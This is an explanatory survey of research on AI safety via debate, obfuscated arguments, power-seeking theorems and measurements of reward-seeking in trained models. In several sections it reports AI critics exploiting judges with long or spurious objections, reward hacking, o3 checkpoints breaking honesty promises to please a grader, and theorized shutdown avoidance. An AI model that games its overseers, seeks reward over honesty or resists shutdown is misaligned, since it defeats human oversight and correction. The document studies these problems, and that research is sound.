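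Counting primes shows why one path is enough. Suppose Alice claims that there are 12 primes below 32, when there are 11. She has to split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to 12. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 5 |
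| 16–31 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice finally claims that 27 is prime, and the judge, who knows that 27 is 3 × 9, gives Bob the win. Two correct counts can't add up to a false total, so at every division at least one of Alice's counts is wrong, and Bob can choose that one to challenge. If she had said 11 and given correct counts throughout, Bob would have had no error to challenge. The judge checks five sums and one number instead of 32 numbers. A debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would need only 1,000 divisions.

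But Bob has to know at every division which count is wrong. He can work this out for numbers below 32, but no known method could count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem assumes that the debaters can.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides unlimited computing power, the theorem depends on several idealizations:

- The debaters play optimally. The theorem doesn't address whether training would find the best strategies, or what happens if the debaters play slightly worse.
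- The judge makes no mistakes on small steps. The theorem also lets us pick a suitable judge for each problem, whereas developers have to use the people available.
- Nothing happens by chance. In a debate about a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could choose a slightly lucky event at every step. Each event would look plausible, though the whole series would be almost impossible.

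Irving and colleagues called the results from complexity theory "analogies only" and raised most of these worries themselves. They expected that if judges were good enough, only the debaters' abilities would limit what debate could do, but they didn't know whether people are good enough judges. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise systems that solve PSPACE problems. It argues that research on such supervision should centre on learning, which the theorem leaves out.

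### A judge with six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from four or six randomly chosen lit pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing lit pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The debaters were search programs that approximated optimal play by trying 10,000 continuations before each move and using the judge to score them.

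| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures are the shares of images on which the judge picked the true digit. When the liar had to commit in advance, the judge chose between two digits rather than ten, which made its task easier, but the liar counted as the winner if any of the nine possible lies worked. Successful lies mostly involved an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels. An honest debater couldn't show the judge the dark spot where part of an 8 was missing.

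The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage with a weak judge, but this judge was weak because it saw only six pixels, rather than because it had too little computing time for the question. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters more capable than the judge. Since AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people, they deliberately gave the debaters an advantage in information rather than in reasoning.

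### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly arguing about physics questions. The dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and made ambiguous statements that they could reinterpret later. To stop this, Barnes and Christiano changed the rules. One new rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question a separate copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate, so if the opponent has changed its story, the copy's answers will contradict it.

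Researchers found no debate rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters can tell that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the wrong step.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice says that it is prime. She splits the range where a factor would have to be into two halves and claims that neither contains one. Bob knows that one half does. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found the factor, and much of modern encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. So he has to guess. After ten rounds, the chance that the remaining range contains the factor is about one in 1,024, and the debate needs about a thousand rounds. The judge ends up checking a tiny range that almost certainly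 contains no factor, and Alice wins.

This debate has the same form as the one about primes below 32, except that Bob can't do the calculation the theorem assumes he can.

A judge could learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest ones. In the construction Barnes and Christiano describe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for that subclaim in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or can assume many false statements, from which it is easy to derive a false answer. Honest arguments were also long, and many depended on every step being right. Two of them had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out,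 and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side.

Irving and others had raised this possibility years earlier, when they pointed out that optimal play could be computationally out of reach. The trials showed that ordinary people could often produce such arguments in plain English, and that judges could hardly distinguish them from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a trained system could use its own concepts to find its way through enormous arguments, but they now called that hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it contained many flaws.

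### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If a calculation takes T steps, some of which consult human judgement, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps (on the order of T log T) to win against any opponent, however powerful. The number of times the judge has to consult people does not grow with T.

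Obfuscation no longer works because Bob can check every step himself. The new assumption is that there is a written argument people could have checked. Barnes and Christiano thought this was often false. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. The honest debater must also predict human judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this.

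The result also extends to judgements that vary from person to person. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

This version also requires that if the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end shifts by less than K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K². In a long argument where every step matters, K can be as large as T, and debate then saves no human effort. Even with K fixed at 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step, presumably because the constants were chosen to make the proof easy.

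### Estimating instead of finding

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to arguments too long to write out. Their solution is that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Each round goes like this:

1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

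In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining subclaim.

Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she earns 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. She can't profit from correcting Bob, whose estimate already implies that her conclusion is false.

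Under the theorem, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward below a limit, and this limit falls as she gives more wrong answers. An honest Alice is guaranteed a positive average reward if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. If Alice instead claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

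The new assumption, stability, excludes many of the arguments that honest debaters wanted to make in the physics trials. If the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable true argument from an obfuscated false one.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than it sounds. Bob needs "comparable" computing effort to Alice, but the bound on his effort contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The guaranteed average reward for honesty can also be tiny. With ρ at 4 and a depth of five, it is 1/4,096, while a single debate can bring a reward of about 1.

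Unusually, the first version of the paper had a mathematical mistake in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Catching delicate arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim to debate or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

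In their example, Alice defends a modelling choice by claiming that most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 support her. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a lie if he checks one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance of catching at least one with ten independent picks. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, her conclusion could depend on a single lie, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can therefore win by pointing out that a single lie would be enough to overturn her claim.

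If each paper's status depends on further subclaims of the same kind, three levels deep, the full tree has 970,299 endpoints, but Bob still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a lie. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. In the 2025 version, Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's, and the guarantee held only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do fundamentally better if they treat human judgement as a black box, as all the earlier theory of debate does. Further progress on delicate arguments would therefore require some theory of how people judge.

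*How to Avoid Debate* uses a similar condition to remove the second debater. It objects to debate because the two systems must be equally able and one of them must be truthful. If an answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong, a judge can question one AI system and spot-check a few of those judgements. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-system method works for every computation that relies on a black box, so some such condition is unavoidable.

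Another 2026 paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues), returns to debaters with unlimited computing power and calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. If Alice writes out the result of each of about a million elementary steps, Bob needs 20 bits to name one of them, and the judge needs three more to check it. More generally, for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In theory, then, the main obstacle is Bob's search for a wrong step rather than the judge's reading time. The model leaves this obstacle out by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power.

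### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the original proposal. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, both in this version and in the one without debate.

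| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, but its effect after the peak matters more. It kept accuracy near the peak for much longer, whereas without it accuracy fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Developers need this most on tasks without known answers, where they can't tell when to stop training.

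The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit objections to 50 to 150 words, and they think debate training probably produces such exploitation by default. In a similar 2026 experiment, Wells and others found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. With these judges, lying became harder than refuting a lie only after the designers restricted the game.

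Other experiments test debate without training the debaters. Many compare it with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual puzzles, and the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The judge's score (macro-F1) runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic changed it as follows:

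| Debater | Judge | Change compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat these differences as a hypothesis about why some pairs succeeded.

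They also found that a single critique produced almost all of the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the theorem, each further exchange lets the judge decide harder problems, so this result supports having a critic more than having long debates. However, when Kenton and colleagues made their judge even weaker, adding a rebuttal made up for the loss.

Experiments with human judges have been less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a true and a false statement on topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a consultancy version, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

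People who had read a debate between two strong AI systems did only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The study had 507 participants, but they were spread over five experiments. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Groups whose members voted with different weights did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

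*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests the idealized assumption that the judge is reliable. In the study, 369 people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding, jargon or faulty logic. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. Of the manipulated debates, the study kept only those that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure measures what deliberate manipulation can do rather than how much style matters in an average debate. Deliberate manipulation is still the relevant case, because training rewards debaters for finding whatever sways the judge.

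Stronger systems may also make any kind of oversight harder. Engels and others (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the gap widened.

### Earlier experiments with hidden texts

Most experiments before 2025 used QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. In 2022, Parrish and others had people write short debates about the passages, and the judges' accuracy did not significantly improve. In 2023, Michael and others let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but GPT-4 debaters didn't help. Khan and others got good results with language models in 2024, again with a hidden text, and found that more persuasive debaters helped the judges more. The same year, Kenton and others tested debate on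 mathematics, programming and logic with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy by less and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in these studies the experimenters told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who hears only a skilled defence of a wrong answer will do badly. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the consultant defend its own answer.

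### Knowing more and thinking better

The theorem is about a judge who has the whole question but too little computing time to answer it. In the hidden-text and digit experiments, the judge could have answered far more easily with the text or the whole image. Debate then works partly as a search for evidence, in which the honest debater quotes the decisive sentence and the judge understands it at once. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which Elasky and colleagues take as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

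A gap in ability is harder to bridge. A critic can show a judge the line of code that contains a bug, but the judge still has to recognize it as a bug, and a false objection may look just as convincing. This would explain why, in the study by Elasky and colleagues, it mattered so much whether the judge checked the critic's claims.

Hidden-text experiments are also unlikely to reveal obfuscated arguments, because such arguments have a flaw that the honest debater can't find, and a debater who has the text can usually find the sentence that settles the question. Good results with hidden texts are therefore little evidence about the problem that Barnes and Christiano couldn't solve. A better test would show the judge everything, use more capable debaters, and include questions on which the debaters can tell that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. The mathematics and programming experiments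 meet the first two conditions, but they weren't designed to meet the third.

Even a well-designed experiment tests the assumptions used to apply the theorem to trained systems, not the theorem itself. Trained systems don't play optimally, so a failure wouldn't contradict the proof. A success might have a much simpler cause, such as a critic that is good at spotting errors.

### False confidence or a useful target

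One could read this history as a case of false confidence. The 2018 theorem covers a huge class of problems, and Barnes and Christiano extended it to an even larger one, NEXP, before they called their hopes too optimistic. Both results depended on debaters who can always find the flaw in a lie, which is close to assuming the central claim. Proofs about unlimited debaters couldn't have shown that this assumption was a problem, and only debates between people, on questions about icebergs and toy trains, showed how serious it was.

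But the theorem also made the proposal precise enough to refute and repair. Obfuscation was one of many problems in the trials, along with evasion and ambiguity. It became a research problem because it contradicted an explicit assumption. Later researchers could then drop that assumption and prove what had to replace it, first a complete written argument and then a conclusion that survives small errors.

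This more favourable reading fits how the theory treats the debaters, but not how it treats the judge. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to a judge who is simply wrong about some questions. Carro and colleagues report a 2026 result by Voudouris and others that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win. The experiments found such errors in people, who were swayed by jargon and padding, and in AI judges, which favoured long objections. A safety case built on debate, like the one Buhl and others sketched in 2025, would have to rule these errors out. None of the experiments described here used the prover-estimator rules or those of Li and colleagues, so they don't show whether the repaired versions work any better with such judges.

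## Theorems about power-seeking

People have cited the power-seeking theorems as reasons for alarm, whereas the proofs about quantilizers and debate could be cited as reasons to trust those proposals. The theorems were an attempt to prove instrumental convergence, the claim that things such as staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom set out this claim in 2012, and Joseph Carlsmith and others used it as the first step in an argument that advanced AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes this as one of the two most central arguments that AI threatens human existence.

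### Power as average achievable value

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues. They replace the 2019 results that Turner had misread. The model is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and a reward for each, in which a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Let V*(s) be the most an agent can collect starting from state s. The power of that state is then

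Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In one example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. It can't leave a room after entering. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either of two states or move between them. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one and must always leave the other. The example assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the agent is very patient.

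| First move | Power of the state it leads to | How often it is the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |
| Go left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on this way of drawing rewards. They start from any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the reverse.

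Thorstad gives an assignment of rewards under which the agent prefers to shut down. Shutdown is worth 3, the two states at the back of the left-hand room are worth 2 each, the two at the back of the right-hand room are worth 1 each, and every other state is worth 0. Swapping the 3 with a 1 from the right-hand room makes the agent go right, and swapping it with a 2 from the left-hand room makes the agent go left. The eight rewards have 1,680 distinct arrangements, and an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward strictly prefers shutdown in 321 of them.

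The general theorems compare what the agent can do after each move. One region contains a copy of another if relabelling states turns every possible path through the second into a possible path through the first. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room, which contains a copy of shutdown. In such cases, the state with the larger region has at least as much power for most reward functions. Under a further condition, moving into the larger region is also at least as likely to be optimal.

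### Where the theorems stop applying

The theorem also requires that no other first move leads to either region. This condition fails if actions are reversible. If the agent could walk back out of the rooms, it could reach the right-hand room by first going left, and we could no longer use the theorem to compare the moves. A patient agent would also lose very little by going the wrong way, though it would still lose every other option by shutting down.

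The copy also has to be exact, which is hard to satisfy when events are partly random. Suppose an agent resting in the right-hand room slips into the other state one time in a hundred. It can no longer stay put as reliably as it could on the left, so the right-hand room no longer contains a copy of the left-hand one. With evenly drawn rewards, going right would still be best most often, but the theorem no longer proves it.

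A large number of states does not guarantee many options either. A loop of 100 states that an agent must go round forever is only one option. If rewards are drawn uniformly, the loop's average reward exceeds the shutdown reward exactly half the time.

Turner and colleagues also proved results that do not rely on symmetries of the environment, and they used one about long-run average reward to discuss shutdown. In the 2022 paper on retargetable decision-makers, which also covers quantilizers, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. Suppose a robot's settings determine which item it picks from a table with an apple and two different pears. If each setting that makes it pick the apple has two rearrangements that make it pick a pear, most settings lead to a pear. The robot doesn't have to be good at choosing, as long as changing its settings can redirect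 it in this way.

This result covers many more kinds of agent, including some that learn. But it still counts possible settings, and developers do not choose a training reward by shuffling numbers.

### From shutdown to disempowerment

Thorstad raises three objections to using the 2021 theorems as evidence of an existential threat. The first is that they support the wrong premise. The argument from instrumental convergence needs three claims, each stronger than the last:

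1. Some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Most people have a use for money but don't rob banks, and an AI system's other goals might likewise outweigh its use for power. Turner and colleagues proved something close to the first claim but did not prove the third. Their result leads to the second claim only if the agents maximize a single reward function.

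If a system were trying to disempower humanity, the tendency to avoid shutdown that Turner and colleagues describe would explain why people could not simply switch it off. Their results about shutdown do not show that any system would try. They connected avoiding shutdown to disempowering others only by conjecturing that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them.

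One defense of the conjecture is that keeping options open takes resources. Thorstad answers with an argument from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve options. Gallow points out that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent could also tend to preserve its options without tending to make them as secure as possible.

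In the theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity also seeks power in this sense, so power-seeking in the theorems is not necessarily the kind people fear.

This objection seems right about what the theorems prove. The theorems still matter for safety, because a system that resists shutdown is a serious problem even if it does not seek power over people. A modeller could also apply them directly to a takeover by showing that the agent's options afterwards would include a copy of all the options it had before. That would be an empirical claim, and Gallow's argument gives a reason to doubt it.

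In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is true in the idea that they will. The older theorems assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, or was trained to, and they make substantial assumptions about its situation. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to a final outcome, and allows the agent to have any utility function over the outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. The agent still has to maximize expected utility, which Tarsney calls "undeniably a substantive assumption".

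In this setting, Tarsney proves that several versions of power are convergent goals, but that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options. In ordinary life, for example, it may be impossible to say whether a general or a newspaper owner has more power without knowing what each wants to do. When two options cannot be ranked in this way, instrumental convergence does not predict which one an agent will choose.

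The prediction is better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome it likes can do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goals are. The result is therefore most informative about the situation people fear most. It is much less informative about an agent that handles somebody's email, because that agent's options mostly differ in which goals they serve.

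### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection replaces the model's single shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can move from any state there to any other in one step. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. With 100 dream states and evenly drawn rewards, a patient agent would choose Dreamland at least 96% of the time.

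Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad choices. They can accept the result, but then developers could remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them alike. That reply is plausible, but it abandons the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

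The second choice is more defensible than it looks. An agent trained to act in the world has probably learned to care about differences between states of the world, such as whether a program runs or a parcel arrives, but it has had no comparable reason to care which sheep it is counting. A defender can therefore treat Dreamland as a single state without merging all the states outside it. This saves the prediction about shutdown, but it requires an assumption about what the agent values, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such assumption. The Dreamland example shows that the states in the graph have to match distinctions the agent cares about. This is one case of a wider problem about how modellers represent a situation.

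### What training leaves open

The third objection is that the number of rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged sets of values. An agent that values shutdown at 3 maximizes the values it has, and its behaviour doesn't depend on where most rearrangements of them would have led.

Thorstad doubts that it could. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If we add blackmail and murder as options, helping is best in only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values to the four options. This does not mean that a decent person is decent by luck, because upbringing does not instill values at random, and neither does training an AI.

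This is the strongest of the three objections, because the 2021 model doesn't represent training. Later theory has also done more to answer it than the other two. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár count only the goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent that has learned one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown when a new situation lets it choose. Training constrains how the agent values what it has already encountered, so they count the possible goals that differ in what training left open.

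The counting argument therefore depends mainly on how much training leaves open. It would be reasonable if an agent's values for new states were unrelated to anything it had learned, but Thorstad expects capable systems to generalize much better than that. To illustrate this, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also points out that many published examples of goals that generalize badly come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

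This answer is good evidence that the model can predict what people would object to, but weaker evidence of what the model would do, because a system that had only learned what its graders like to read would give the same answer.

### Modelling selection during training

Researchers have recently begun to model training itself, instead of counting the goals it might produce, to explain why some traits become more common in a network during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove those pressures. Researchers mostly argue about them in words, and the authors hope that measurements will let them test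 those arguments. The authors checked the framework on several training set-ups and models.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the basic idea with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the probability of every output by a weight w, which is larger for outputs with more reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If z is 1 for outputs that have some trait and 0 for the others, the trait's share changes by

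change in share = Cov(w, z) / average of w,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with the trait tend to have larger weights. With invented numbers, suppose that 10% of outputs have the trait, and that their average weight is 1.3, compared with 1 for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027 and the average weight is 1.03, so the share rises by about 2.6 percentage points, to 12.6%. The reward doesn't have to depend on the trait. It is enough that the trait often appears together with something the reward does depend on.

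An experiment illustrates this with a toy policy, a table of probabilities for a finite set of actions, trained with a standard algorithm, GRPO. Only an action's quality affected its reward. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The equation closely matched both changes. When no action had the trait, its share stayed at zero.

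That last case differs clearly from the power-seeking theorems. In the 2021 count, a thousand reward functions that favour staying on outweigh one that favours shutdown. In a model of selection, behaviour that never occurs doesn't count, because training can only amplify behaviour that the network already shows at least occasionally and that goes along with reward. To predict power-seeking this way, a researcher has to find out how often it appears during training and whether it is rewarded. Thorstad asked for roughly this kind of assumption about training.

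Researchers have studied reward-seeking more closely than any other trait. A reward-seeking model tries to do what it believes its grader will reward. This differs from scoring well, because a network can reliably take rewarded actions without having any notion of reward, as Turner argued in 2022. Turner later dismissed the early power-seeking work for the same reason.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over habits that merely earn it. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, including those where a habit learned elsewhere is useless. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is varied enough. When starting probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales,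 the boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability has to be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

### Measuring whom a model tries to please

A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task. Any difference in the copies' behavior on the same test shows how far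 the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs in, instead of stating them in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognize a stated preference as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The shares of promises broken were:

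| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it expected to be rewarded for. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader's style preferences more, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at acting on whatever the documents taught. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

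These results weaken Thorstad's appeal to models' statements. The late version of o3 often wrote its choice explicitly in its reasoning, and it broke the promise even when it had noted the conflict there. But these versions of o3, unlike GPT-4o, had not been through safety training, and breaking a promise in a coding task is very different from seizing power. Højmark and colleagues also think reward-seeking can vary with context, so a model might seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

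The method also does not reveal why a model follows its grader. The model might pursue approval for its own sake, or it might act to avoid modification and keep its options open until it can pursue another goal. The second possibility is close to what the power-seeking theorems describe, but both produce the same behaviour in these tests. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case even a model that pursues approval for its own sake might try to take control of the process that rewards it.

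The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. A single small replication can't show whether the difference comes from the model, the amount of training or the variety of tasks. *Physics of RL* suggests investigating this by training copies of one model on more and less varied tasks and measuring how far each follows its grader.

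## When a result carries over to a real system

Højmark and colleagues found reward-seeking in o3, but a small replication did not find it in Olmo 3. Researchers call the extent to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it external validity. An experimenter can investigate it by repeating the experiment on another system. A theorem is true wherever its conditions hold, so a modeller has to argue that a real system meets those conditions or would behave similarly without them. Philosophers have studied such arguments mostly in biology and economics, where modellers also lack a theory exact enough to correct their models.

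### Changing one assumption at a time

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins advised modellers to look for results that several models share despite their different false assumptions. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates this with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, prey multiply at rate *r*, predators die at rate *m*, and *a* and *b* describe how well predators catch prey and turn them into young. The average populations are

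predators = *r*/*a*

prey = *m*/(*a* × *b*)

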